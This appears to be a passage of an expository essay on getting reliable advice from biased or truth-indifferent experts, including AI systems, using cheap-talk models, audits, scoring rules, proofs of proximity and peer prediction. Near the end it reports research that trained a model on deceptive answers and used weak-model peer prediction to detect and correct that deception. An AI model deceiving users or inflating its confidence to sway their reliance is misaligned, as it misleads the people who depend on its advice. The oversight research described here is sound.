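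Medical training protects less when the advice is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

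A user could try to learn from experience when to ignore an adviser. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI model argued for an assigned answer over five conversations. When students were told the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently right adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the right adviser 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time. A user in the hard case gets no such feedback and may keep following an adviser who makes them less accurate than they would be alone.

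Another approach is to let the AI decide some questions and have people decide the rest. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The AI was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. On the 280 where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

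Jain and colleagues then tested what to show the people who rated the difficult sentences. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with no clear gain overall. Showing only search results and quotations from web pages worked best. Individual accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did not fall on the others. With this help, the combined method reached 91.3% accuracy.

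That is just above the bar in the running example, but later attempts on other tasks have done worse. Xu and colleagues divided the questions between people and the AI and gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone. People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor predictor of which ones.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used 3,957 questions on which people and AI were almost equally accurate, at 62.5% and 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time, but none of the methods tested for choosing between them reliably beat the better of the two. On questions the AI got wrong, people were right 20.6% of the time when they saw its three most likely answers, compared with 36.7% without help. The comparison was observational, so the help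 may not explain the whole difference.

These methods also depend on the AI having no reason to inflate its confidence score. An expert paid for each accepted answer would profit from appearing sure, and the user would then choose the wrong questions to decide alone.

Solo accuracy can also change over time. In a later round of fact-checking by Jain and colleagues, more practiced raters were right 82.7% of the time without help, up from 75.1%. Showing them evidence no longer significantly changed their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced it.

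Relying on AI can instead weaken a person's own ability. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group could ask GPT-5 for help with the first 12. On the last three, when no one had help, that group did worse and gave up more often than those who had worked alone from the start.

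## Relaxing a condition only part of the way

Most advisers fall between the friend who is an eye surgeon and the expert who cares only about the fee. Likewise, a user may have a week instead of an hour, or be able to check only a few answers. Some of these partial improvements help in proportion to their size, while others don't help until they are large enough.

### An expert who is partly on the user's side

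Economists usually study partly truthful advice with a model that Crawford and Sobel (1982) set out in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Imagine a roofer who has inspected a roof and knows what share of it needs replacing, a number ω between 0 and 1. The owner hasn't seen the damage and considers every value equally likely. The owner wants to replace exactly ω, but the roofer would like the owner to replace ω + *b*, where *b* is the roofer's bias. If the owner replaces a share *a*, their losses are

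owner: (a − ω)²

roofer: (a − ω − b)²

The roofer can say anything without penalty, and the owner can't check it. But unlike an expert who is indifferent to the truth, this roofer cares what the roof needs, and a roofer with a small bias doesn't want to replace a sound roof.

Suppose the bias is 0.05. If the owner subtracts 5 points from the roofer's figure, the roofer adds 10, the owner learns to subtract 10, and so on. The owner therefore can't keep relying on exact figures, though vague statements can still be credible.

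Let the roofer say only which of several ranges ω falls in. An owner who believes this replaces the midpoint of the range. A roofer whose ω lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges must find their midpoints equally good, or roofers with values near the boundary would gain by naming the wrong range. If x, y and z are neighboring boundaries, the roofer at y wants y + b, which must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

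y + b = ½[(x + y)/2 + (y + z)/2]

This simplifies to z − y = (y − x) + 4b, so each range is 4*b* longer than the one below it, as Wolitzky (2024) derives in *Lecture 4*. If the lowest range has length *L*, then *N* ranges fill the whole interval when

NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since *L* has to be positive, the number of messages the owner can usefully distinguish is the largest *N* for which 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

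With a bias of 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the roofer can use at most three messages. The ranges have lengths 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, with cut-offs near 0.13 and 0.47. The roofer in effect says "a little", "some" or "a lot", and the owner replaces 7%, 30% or 73% of the roof. High claims are the least precise because the roofer is tempted to make them falsely.

The last column of the table shows how often the owner's choice is within 10 percentage points of what the roof needs.

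| Bias (*b*) | Messages | Owner's average loss | Within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 91% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 53% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 40% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 30% |
| 0.24 | 2 | 0.078 | 22% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 | 20% |

When the bias is 0.25 or more, there is only one message, so the owner learns nothing from it. The owner replaces half the roof whatever the roofer says, as they would if deciding alone.

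The owner's loss changes gradually with the roofer's bias, even though the number of messages changes in jumps. When the bias is just below 0.25, the lower of the two ranges is so short that the roofer almost never names it, and the advice is nearly worthless. The advice gradually improves as the bias shrinks. But an owner who needs to be within 10 points 90% of the time needs a roofer with a bias below about 0.0107. A roofer who wants only 5 points too much, a bias of 0.05, is close to being on the owner's side but is still far too biased to meet that requirement.

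### Advice that everyone ignores

A small bias makes useful advice possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the owner ignores everything the roofer says, the roofer has no reason to base the advice on the roof's condition, and the owner is right to ignore advice that isn't based on it. Neither can do better by changing only their own behavior, so this is an equilibrium, which economists call babbling. It exists even when the bias is zero.

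There is reason to expect something better than babbling. Both sides lose less on average with more messages, so both would rather use three. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, also describes a test that rules out the less informative equilibria in this model. The test is whether an expert with the lowest possible number would prefer to prove that number.

Suppose a roofer with a bias of 0.05 inspects a roof that needs no work. The roofer would like 5% of it replaced. Under babbling, the owner replaces half, so the roofer would rather convince the owner that the roof is sound. With two messages, the owner replaces 20% on hearing the lower one, and the roofer would still rather prove the truth. With three, the owner replaces 7% on hearing the lowest, which the roofer prefers to no replacement, so only the three-message equilibrium passes the test. The owner has some reason to believe a roofer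 who says the roof is sound, because roofers who want extra work seldom gain by denying that any is needed.

If the roofer earns a commission on every square meter replaced and doesn't care what the roof needs, the roofer always prefers a complete replacement. Whatever the roof's condition, the roofer would send the message that led the owner to replace the most, so the owner could learn nothing about the roof from it.

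Even an expert with no interest in the truth can sometimes give useful advice about which of two things is better. In an example from Wolitzky, a seller has two goods and earns the same amount whichever one the buyer takes. The buyer's value for each good is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. Without advice, the buyer buys with probability 1/2. If the seller reports which good is better, that probability rises to 2/3, and the seller gains nothing by naming the wrong one.

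But the seller also gains nothing by naming the right one, as long as the buyer believes the report. If one good paid a slightly larger commission, the seller would always recommend that one. Wolitzky suggests that equilibria like this may not survive small changes in what the expert wants.

### How much the protocol matters

The cut-off at 0.25 applies when the expert speaks once and the message always arrives intact. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, found that unreliable communication can help. If messages sometimes get garbled, an owner who hears "a little" replaces somewhat more in case the message is wrong. That is closer to what the roofer wants, so the roofer is more willing to admit that the roof needs only a little work. With the right amount of noise, advice can be informative at any bias below 0.5.

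The improvement can be tiny. In an example from Blume and colleagues with a bias of 0.10, one message in 126 goes wrong, and the owner's average loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) also showed, in *Straight Talk*, that many rounds of talk improve the possible outcomes over a single statement for biases between 0.125 and about 0.354. A long relationship can help even more. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), the same two parties deal with each other repeatedly and care almost as much about the future as about the present. As the bias grows without limit, the user's lowest possible loss rises to only about 0.017. The user would need an expert with a bias of about 0.053 to do that well in a single conversation.

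These are the best outcomes available, and two strangers might not reach them. However, *Truthful AI Advisors* reports that people in laboratory versions of the game often reveal more than the one-shot model allows, and that the AI models it tested did too. At a bias of 0.12, the best equilibrium conveys about 18% of the information about the hidden number, on the paper's measure, while the AI models' messages conveyed about 82%. A user who assumed that every slightly biased adviser was as evasive as the theory suggests would ignore good advice.

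Precise advice fails because the roof owner corrects for the roofer's bias. If the owner could promise to do exactly what the roofer asked, the roofer would ask for ω + *b* and the owner's loss would be only *b*². At a bias of 0.05 that is 0.0025, less than a sixth of the loss with three messages. The owner can't credibly make this promise, because after hearing the exact figure they would want to subtract the 0.05.

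Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, studied an expert who knows the results of many possible actions. For example, a patient who learns which treatment the doctor likes best can't work out which is best for the patient, because there is no simple number to subtract for the doctor's bias. In the paper's equilibrium, the expert recommends the exact action that suits the expert, and the user takes it despite knowing about the bias. The outcome is *b* away from the user's ideal.

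A complex domain can therefore make a slightly biased expert's advice more precise. The user still loses from the bias, and loses more as it grows. This expert also cares about the outcome, so the result doesn't help a user whose expert earns the same fee for good and bad advice.

### Auditing one decision in ten

The user can make lying expensive by checking a random sample of the expert's answers. Suppose the expert gains 100 by misleading the user. If an audit exposes this, the expert loses the gain and pays a penalty of 900. When the user audits a share *p* of decisions, the expert's expected profit from misleading is

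100(1 − p) − 900p = 100 − 1,000p

This reaches zero when *p* is 10%. At any higher rate, an expert who cares only about money does better by telling the truth. If an audit takes ten hours, auditing one decision in ten takes an average of one hour per decision, which is how much time the user has in the running example.

Audits can help even a user who has no time to check any answer before the decision is due. The penalty can come months later, as long as the expert expects it when giving the advice.

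A larger penalty allows the user to audit less often:

| Penalty on top of the lost gain | Share of decisions to audit | Average hours per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 100 | 50% | 5 |
| 400 | 20% | 2 |
| 900 | 10% | 1 |
| 9,900 | 1% | 0.1 |

Auditing below the required rate does not deter the expert from misleading the user. Suppose that in half of all decisions the expert can make the 100 by advising the opposite of what they believe. If the user audits 9% of decisions, misleading still earns the expert an average of 10, so the expert does it whenever they can. The user would then be right about 50% of the time by following the advice, and 60% of the time by deciding alone. If the user audits 11%, misleading loses the expert an average of 10, so the expert gives honest advice and the user is right 97% of the time, well above the 90% bar.

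This jump depends on every temptation being the same size. With a mix of temptations, or of experts, auditing helps gradually. For example, if the gains from misleading are spread evenly between 0 and 200, auditing 5% of decisions deters about 24% of the misleading advice, 10% deters half and 15% deters 79%. The user has to audit about 18% to deter all of it.

### What audits take for granted

The average of one hour is meaningful only for a user with many decisions, because a user with a single decision spends either ten hours or none. That user could still roll a ten-sided die and audit if it lands on 1, but the expert has to believe they would go through with it. When the die lands on 1, the user already expects the advice to be honest and has little reason to spend ten hours confirming it. If the expert foresees this, the threat fails. A user who faces the same expert a thousand times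 has a better reason to carry out the audits, because they have a reputation to protect.

The audits also have to show whether the advice was misleading. If they catch only half of the misleading answers, the user has to audit twice as often. False accusations make things worse. Suppose an audit flags 80% of misleading answers but also 20% of honest ones. The user then has to audit about 16% of decisions, and an honest expert pays an average of 29 per decision in undeserved penalties. Good experts may refuse to work unless the user pays them more. If an audit flags half of the honest answers and half of the misleading ones, no amount of auditing is enough.

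Even a ten-hour audit might not identify the right choice for the person with the glasses, because that choice depends partly on how much they dislike wearing them.

Penalties work only if the expert has enough to lose. If the user can take at most 300 on top of the expert's gain, they need to audit a quarter of all decisions, at 2.5 hours each on average. If one misleading answer is worth a million to the expert, the user has to audit 99.9% of such decisions even with a penalty of 900. Rare, very profitable betrayals are therefore the hardest to deter by sampling.

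The expert must also be unable to predict the audits. If the user never audits half of the decisions and the expert can tell which half, the expert can mislead the user on those decisions without being caught, even if the overall audit rate is 10%. The user should therefore choose which decisions to audit after receiving the answers.

### Letting the claim decide what to check

Economists call this subject costly state verification, after Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In Townsend's setting, people have uncertain incomes that nobody else can see without paying to verify them. The cost of verification is one possible explanation for why so many loans are simple debts, with a fixed repayment that doesn't vary with the borrower's success.

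A shop owner owes $80,000 and has a yearly profit that is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $200,000. The lender inspects the books only if the owner claims to be unable to pay. An owner who made $150,000 gains nothing by claiming $90,000, since the repayment is the same, and claiming $50,000 would bring an inspection. The lender therefore inspects in only 40% of years, and doesn't need a lottery to decide when to inspect, because any lie that could benefit the owner would lead to an inspection.

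A user can treat advice the same way. If a clinic earns money only by operating, the patient can accept "keep your glasses" without an audit and reserve audits for recommendations to operate. If honest clinics recommend surgery half the time, auditing one in ten of those recommendations means auditing one decision in twenty instead of one in ten, which halves the cost. The expert in the running example, by contrast, profits from agreeing with the user, so the suspicious advice is whatever matches the user's first guess.

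In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) removed the penalties. In their model, a decision-maker has one object to give away, several people want it, and each privately knows how much good would come from giving it to them. Nobody can pay anyone, but the decision-maker can check a claim at a cost.

The best procedure uses a favored person and a threshold. Suppose a research director with one grant favors group A and sets the threshold at 70. If groups B and C claim values of 40 and 60, the director gives A the grant without checking anyone. If C claims 85 and no one claims more, the director checks C's claim and gives C the grant only if it is true.

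This way, the director sometimes passes over a better project. If A's project is worth 30, C's honest claim of 60 still isn't enough to win. In exchange, the director avoids checking differences too small to be worth the cost. But when a claim does call for a check, the director has to check it every time, because a liar can lose nothing more than the grant. As the first row of the audit table shows, checking one claim in ten deters nobody when there is no penalty.

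### Accepting an approximately correct answer

Under the accuracy bar, each decision has so far been either right or wrong. A user can also relax the bar by accepting answers that are slightly off. For example, a patient who would refuse surgery if the risk of dry eyes were above 20% doesn't need to know whether the risk is 28% or 30%.

This kind of tolerance can greatly reduce how much the user must read. Suppose an expert delivers a million records and claims that all are correct. If just one is bad, the user must read 950,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it. If the user only minds when at least 1% are bad, 300 records chosen at random are enough, because the chance that all 300 are good is then at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the user needs about 3,000. The user must read more records as the tolerance shrinks, but for a large collection the number hardly depends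 on the collection's size.

Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson (2013), in *Interactive proofs of proximity*, also let the checker question an untrusted expert. Without reading the whole input, the checker must, with high probability, accept every correct input and reject every input that is far from correct. Inputs that are wrong but nearly correct may pass. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) makes this weaker guarantee part of a proposal for AI safety.

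*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) applies the idea to claims about AI systems. Suppose a developer claims that its system answers 97% of medical questions correctly, and an auditor wants to detect a false claim if the real figure is 96% or less. An auditor working alone would have to grade about 3,600 answers to distinguish 97% from 96% with 95% confidence.

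With the developer's help, the auditor can grade far fewer:

1. The auditor picks 50,000 questions at random, and the developer grades the system's answers to all of them.
2. The auditor rejects the claim unless the developer's grades show at least 96.8% correct.
3. The auditor chooses 500 of those answers at random, grades them again, and rejects the claim if any grade is false.

If the system's real accuracy is 96%, its accuracy on the sample is almost certainly below 96.2%. To report 96.8%, the developer has to falsify at least 0.6% of the grades. The chance that 500 random checks miss every false grade is 0.994⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%.

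In general, if *g* is the gap the auditor wants to detect, the developer grades on the order of 1/g² answers and the auditor on the order of 1/g. Halving the gap would quadruple the number of answers an auditor must grade alone, but only double it with the developer's help. Couteau and colleagues proved that no protocol can improve on these orders of magnitude.

If the questions have to come from real patients, the auditor must still collect about 1/g² of them, and no conversation with the developer can reduce that number. A public program that generates questions from a random seed would avoid the collecting, but the auditor would then be measuring the system's accuracy on artificial questions. The developer must also be unable to change the system after learning which questions the auditor picked.

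Disagreement between honest graders creates a sharper limit. The protocol that allows for it works only if the gap is more than twice the average disagreement. To detect a gap of one percentage point, the auditor and the developer must disagree on fewer than 0.5% of answers, which would be hard for two doctors to achieve. With a five-point gap, the limit is 2.5%. The work grows quickly as disagreement approaches that limit. At 2%, the auditor already has to do about 25 times as much work as with perfect agreement.

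Approximation doesn't work for some questions. A proof with one false line among 17 million differs very little from a valid proof, but it may prove nothing. A user who read 300 random lines would have about a 1 in 57,000 chance of finding the error. In *A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)*, Goldreich (2026) writes that their method covers every property in a large class, roughly those that computers can decide very quickly by working in parallel. But Gur and Rothblum found properties for which even a written proof as long as the data saves the checker little reading.

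### Gradual gains and thresholds

Lowering the required accuracy reduces the resources that most, but not all, of the methods in the running example need. The table uses the earlier formulas for asking, learning and checking, and the expert who gains 100 and risks a penalty of 900.

| Accuracy bar | Experts who must be truthful | Hours of study | Wrong answers a check must catch | Decisions to audit | Can the user decide alone? |
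|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 830 | 89% | 10% | No |
| 80% | 64% | 390 | 75% | 10% | No |
| 70% | 43% | 160 | 57% | 10% | No |
| 60% | – | – | – | – | Yes |

More truthful experts, more study and better checks all raise accuracy gradually, so a user who accepts lower accuracy needs less of each. Reducing bias works the same way once the bias is below the point where advice becomes worthless. Auditing a single kind of temptation is different because the expert either misleads or doesn't, so accepting 70% accuracy instead of 90% doesn't reduce the number of audits needed. A user who wants to decide alone also gains nothing from a lower accuracy target until it falls to 60%, the accuracy they reach without experts.

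If a user needs a minimum level of accuracy, gradual gains don't help until they reach that level. Studying for 500 hours would prevent more than half of the user's mistakes, but that isn't enough for someone who needs at least 90% accuracy.

Two partial relaxations can succeed together when neither is enough alone. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from experts who lose nothing by lying to experts whose statements are fully verifiable, with experts who lose something by lying in between. Suppose an expert can gain 100 by misleading the user but would give up 40 to avoid doing so. Those scruples alone won't stop the expert, and auditing 6% of decisions won't stop an expert without scruples. Together they work, because the scruples reduce the net gain to 60 and the audits take away exactly that much. The user now spends an average of 36 minutes per decision on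 audits instead of an hour. At a 5% audit rate, misleading would again be worth 10 to the expert, who would do it every time.

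## Whether all four conditions are needed, and what the list leaves out

Each of the four conditions can hold or fail, which gives 16 combinations. If dropping any one condition makes the problem easy, only the combination with all four is hard. This claim can be tested by checking just the four combinations in which exactly three conditions hold. A method that works in one of these cases also works when more conditions fail, because the user can ignore the extra help. For instance, a user who can check answers loses nothing if the expert also happens to be truthful.

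The claim that relaxing any one of the four conditions makes the problem easy is refuted if even one problem lacks a condition and is still hard. Each of the four methods has left at least one such problem unsolved.

| Condition dropped | What the user's method also needs | A hard problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-indifferent expert | A competent, forthcoming expert whom the user can recognize | An honest surgeon whom the user can't tell from one who wants the fee |
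| Short time budget | A decision that can wait and a user who can learn enough | A student whose accuracy levels off at 85% |
| Complex domain | A check that covers the real question and misses few errors | A check that catches 95% of bad arguments, when the expert can try 50 |
| High accuracy bar | A tolerable bar no higher than solo accuracy | A bar of 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, where people alone get 12.5% |

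Writing these requirements into the conditions would make the claim true, but mostly by definition. "Truthful" would then mean competent, forthcoming and recognizable. "Enough time" would mean enough to reach the bar, so a user who had enough time could obviously reach it.

The first condition, that the expert is indifferent to the truth, can be removed in two ways. The expert may want the user to get the right answer or the wrong one. Replacing an indifferent surgeon with a hostile one removes the condition but doesn't help the user.

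### Three conditions in one inequality

The conditions also overlap, because the definition of a complex domain includes the time budget. On a strict reading, if a domain is still complex for a user with unlimited time, they can't find the answer however long they study, so learning fails by definition. Complexity also depends on the required accuracy. A medical student might be able to work out answers with 80% accuracy but not 95%, and the definition doesn't specify whether that counts as working them out.

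Time, complexity and the bar are easier to treat as parts of one comparison. Let A(T, D) be the accuracy the user can reach in *T* hours in domain *D* without taking anything the expert says on trust. The user may still use an expert's answer after confirming it. If the accuracy bar is *B*, the user needs outside help when

A(T, D) < B

None of the works discussed so far states this inequality, so the case for it depends on how well it fits the examples. In the running example, the left side is 60.1% after an hour of study and the right side is 90%. Studying for 830 hours raises the left side to 90%. A good enough check also raises the left side, and accepting 60% accuracy lowers the right side.

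The inequality also covers combinations that a list of separate conditions can't describe. On the learning curve from earlier, 160 hours of study are enough for a 70% bar but far too few for a 90% bar, and one hour would be far too little even for the 70% bar.

A truthful expert changes neither the bar nor how well the user can do alone, but the user can trust the expert's answer and be right 97% of the time. This leaves four combinations instead of sixteen, because all that matters is whether the user can reach the bar alone and whether they can identify a truthful expert. The problem is hard only when the user can do neither.

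| Case | Accuracy without trust | Bar | Truthful expert identified? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 60.1% | 90% | No | Hard |
| The same user calls a friend who is an eye surgeon | 60.1% | 90% | Yes | Easy |
| Student with unlimited time who levels off | 85% | 90% | No | Hard |
| Unhurried readers on the hardest QuALITY questions | 89.1% | 90% | No | Hard, narrowly |
| Riemann proof checked in Lean | Nearly 100% | 90% | No | Easy |
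| Humanity's Last Exam with a modest bar | 12.5% | 50% | No | Hard |

The third and last rows are counterexamples to the list of conditions, which implies that unlimited time or a modest bar is enough to make the problem easy. The inequality also fits the bowel cancer patient's case if *T* is the time until waiting becomes too dangerous.

Its main weakness is that users seldom know their own *A*. An average also hides how much harm each mistake does.

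The inequality wrongly predicts that a more ordinary problem is hard. A mayor can't forecast next weekend's rain accurately, and the town's weather forecaster may care only about money. But by Monday everyone will know whether it rained, so the mayor can pay the forecaster for being right.

### Paying for accuracy when results arrive soon

The four conditions leave out one difficulty that Ought named, the long wait for results. This is a separate condition because on Tuesday the mayor can't yet check a forecast against Saturday's weather, which can only determine what the forecaster earns afterwards.

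A scoring rule turns a forecast and the outcome into a payment. Suppose the forecaster reports a probability *r* of rain, and *x* is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. One version of the quadratic score, also called the Brier score, is

1 − (x − r)²

A forecaster who believes that rain is 80% likely can expect the following scores.

| Reported chance of rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score |
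|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

The expected score is 0.84 − (r − 0.8)², so exaggerating lowers it by the square of the exaggeration. The loss follows the same rule whatever the forecaster believes. Economists call a score strictly proper if an expert can maximize its expected value only by reporting what they believe.

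This works even if the forecaster doesn't care about the truth. An expert who cares only about the score is ideal, and the difficulty starts when the expert has a stake in the decision. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if rain is likely enough. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback.

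Suppose the mayor pays $100 times the quadratic score and rents the hall if the forecast chance of rain is above 50%. A forecaster who believes rain is 30% likely expects $79 for saying so and about $75 for saying slightly more than 50%. A $5 kickback for the higher forecast would therefore make lying more profitable than telling the truth.

Boutilier's solution adds a payment that cancels the stake. A mayor who knows that the kickback is $20 can deduct $20 from the forecaster's pay whenever the town rents the hall. A mayor who knows only that it is between $18 and $22 can also deduct $20, which leaves a stake of at most $2. The forecaster might still exaggerate, but by no more than about 14 percentage points, because a larger exaggeration would cost the forecaster more than $2.

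### When only the chosen option has a result

The weekend's weather doesn't depend on where the mayor holds the ceremony, so a weather forecast can be scored whatever the mayor decides. In most decisions, the outcome being forecast does depend on the choice. A patient who keeps their glasses never finds out how eye surgery would have gone, so nobody can score a forecast of its result.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this can reward a lie. In its example, a company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. Earlier forecasters have put the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last forecaster agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays for improvements on the earlier forecast, but only for the option it chooses.

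If the last forecaster is honest, the company chooses wind. The forecaster earns nothing, because the earlier forecast for wind was already right. If the forecaster instead claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment. The forecaster then earns an expected 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast, under a version of the quadratic score that doubles the penalty for errors.

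Chen and colleagues prove that in such a market, strictly proper scoring requires the company to give every option some chance of being chosen. Experts have no reason to be accurate about an option the company will never try. The company also has to divide each score by the probability of choosing that option. Chen and colleagues compare this to an overworked teaching assistant who grades one random question on each exam. If the assistant is less likely to pick some questions but gives them correspondingly more weight, students have no reason to neglect them.

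In the running example, a user could follow the expert's advice 95% of the time and do the opposite 5% of the time. Accuracy would be

0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.03 = 92.3%

This is above the bar, and the user could do the opposite up to about 7% of the time without falling below it. A company that makes many small decisions might accept that. A patient is unlikely to let a die roll decide whether to have an operation, and an expert who doubts that the patient would follow the roll has less reason to be accurate. Making the rejected option less likely raises the payments. If the user takes it only once in a hundred times, a score worth $100 becomes a payment of $10,000.

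Two proposals avoid the lottery. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of a related outcome, or proxy, that people can observe whichever option the user takes. For example, an eye surgeon could predict how many other patients with similar eyes will have dry-eye symptoms three months after surgery. The user then has to judge whether the proxy is relevant, which is difficult in a complex domain. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has experts compete for a fixed total score, which lets the user simply choose the option with the best forecast.

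The user can also ask for a recommendation instead of a forecast for each option. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows that rewarding accuracy alone is then a mistake. Suppose the best option could lead to any of four outcomes with equal probability, while a bad option always leads to the same poor outcome. Under a standard quadratic score, an honest forecast earns an expected 1/4 for the best option and 1 for the bad one. The expert therefore recommends the bad option, whose outcome is easier to predict.

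Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the scoring rules that avoid this problem amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the user's result. An expert who owns 5% of a project's profit wants the user to choose the most profitable option. With several experts, the user also has to stop them from betting against the project, or some could profit from its failure.

These shares work better for a company than for a patient. A company's profit appears in its accounts, but only the patient knows how much they mind dry eyes, and a patient who pays the surgeon in proportion to their satisfaction could save money by understating it.

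Results also don't always show who knew more. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026), a decision maker chooses between a safe option and a risky one, and an adviser gives an opinion. A simple score can identify the better-informed of the two if the adviser speaks first and circumstances change between decisions, but no score can if the decision maker acts first and circumstances stay the same. An adviser who knows the safe option is worse can't prove it if nobody sees the result of the risky one. For example, the person with the glasses could keep them for life and never learn whether a surgeon who recommended the operation was right.

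### When someone else has to grade the advice

An expert who discounts future income by 10% a year values $100 due in ten years at $39 today. Outcomes that take years to appear are even harder to use for training an AI system, because the system needs a reward during training. The usual substitute is a grader who judges the advice now, but the expert may be able to influence the grader.

Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, puts the requirement this way: the report "must not write its own answer key". The advice should affect what the user decides, but not the standard by which the user later pays for it. Della Penna derives a condition under which honesty is guaranteed to pay:

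γ > D + 2Lε

Here γ is how much more the expert would expect to earn from honest advice than from dishonest advice under an independent grader, and *D* is the expert's stake in the decision. *L* measures how much the payment depends on the grade, and ε is the most the expert's own report can shift the probabilities of the grades.

Suppose the user pays an expert $100 for advice that the grader marks as right, and the expert has a $50 stake in the decision. If the expert is right 97% of the time, they expect $97 from honest advice and $3 from recommending the opposite, so γ is $94 and *L* is $100.

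| Influence on the grade (ε) | Right side with a $100 payment | Guaranteed with $100 (γ = $94)? | Right side with a $1,000 payment | Guaranteed with $1,000 (γ = $940)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | Yes | $50 | Yes |
| 0.1 | $70 | Yes | $250 | Yes |
| 0.3 | $110 | No | $650 | Yes |
| 0.5 | $150 | No | $1,050 | No |

A larger payment can outweigh the stake in the decision, because the stake stays at $50. It can't make up for a grader whom the expert can sway too easily, because the reward for swaying the grader grows with the payment. The user can reduce that influence by having something the expert can't affect decide the grade in a randomly chosen half of the cases. This halves ε, so in the last row the right side with a $1,000 payment falls to $550 and the guarantee holds again.

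In the surgery example, a patient who grades the advice by how convincing it sounds gives the expert a lot of influence over the grade.

### Comparing experts with one another

The list also leaves out the condition that the user cannot consult several comparable, independent experts. A user who can may be able to learn something by comparing their answers, even without understanding the answers or ever seeing an outcome.

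Qiu, Carroll and Allen begin their slides introducing the idea with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does the smaller circle rotate? The answer is four, because going around the larger circle adds a rotation, but most people say three. The puzzle appeared on the SAT in 1982, and the person who set it got it wrong.

Someone who knows that the answer to a puzzle is four can often guess that other people will say three, while someone who says three usually expects everyone else to agree. A user who can't solve the puzzle can therefore ask each person to answer it and to predict the others' answers. If Alice correctly predicts Bob's answer but Bob fails to predict hers, Alice probably knows more.

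This assumes that Alice and Bob are honest. If the user rewards people for predicting others and for being hard to predict, Alice does well by answering at random while making sincere predictions. Economists have developed methods called peer prediction that remove such incentives. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts one of them to language models.

In their version, the experts only answer the question. A separate model, which can be much weaker, predicts one expert's answer before and after seeing another's. Qiu and colleagues call this model the "expert", but "predictor" is clearer here. If the predictor is trying to guess Bob's answer, Alice's score is

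log P(Bob's answer | Alice's answer) − log P(Bob's answer)

If the predictor gave Bob's answer a probability of 20% before seeing Alice's and 60% afterwards, Alice earns log 3, or about 1.10. If the probability instead falls to 10%, Alice earns −0.69. The procedure repeats this for every pair of experts, and for each predictor if there are several.

Qiu and colleagues show that if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are related, an expert who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest too. No other equilibrium gives any expert a higher payoff. If those starting beliefs differ, a similar but approximate result holds as long as there are many experts and predictors, all drawn from the same varied population.

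To test the method, they first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which they computed using a predictor about one-sixtieth of Llama's size. This second round of training restored most of the accuracy lost in the first. It also worked better than training on grades from a judge with 7 billion parameters. Neither method used the correct answers.

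Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores separated honest models from deceptive ones. A model that graded the answers directly did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the predictor's size, and it generally worked better as the gap grew. They explain that a strong predictor can largely work out the answer alone, while a weak one has to rely on what the other expert said. A misleading answer therefore harms a weak predictor's guess more, and the expert who gave it gets a lower score.

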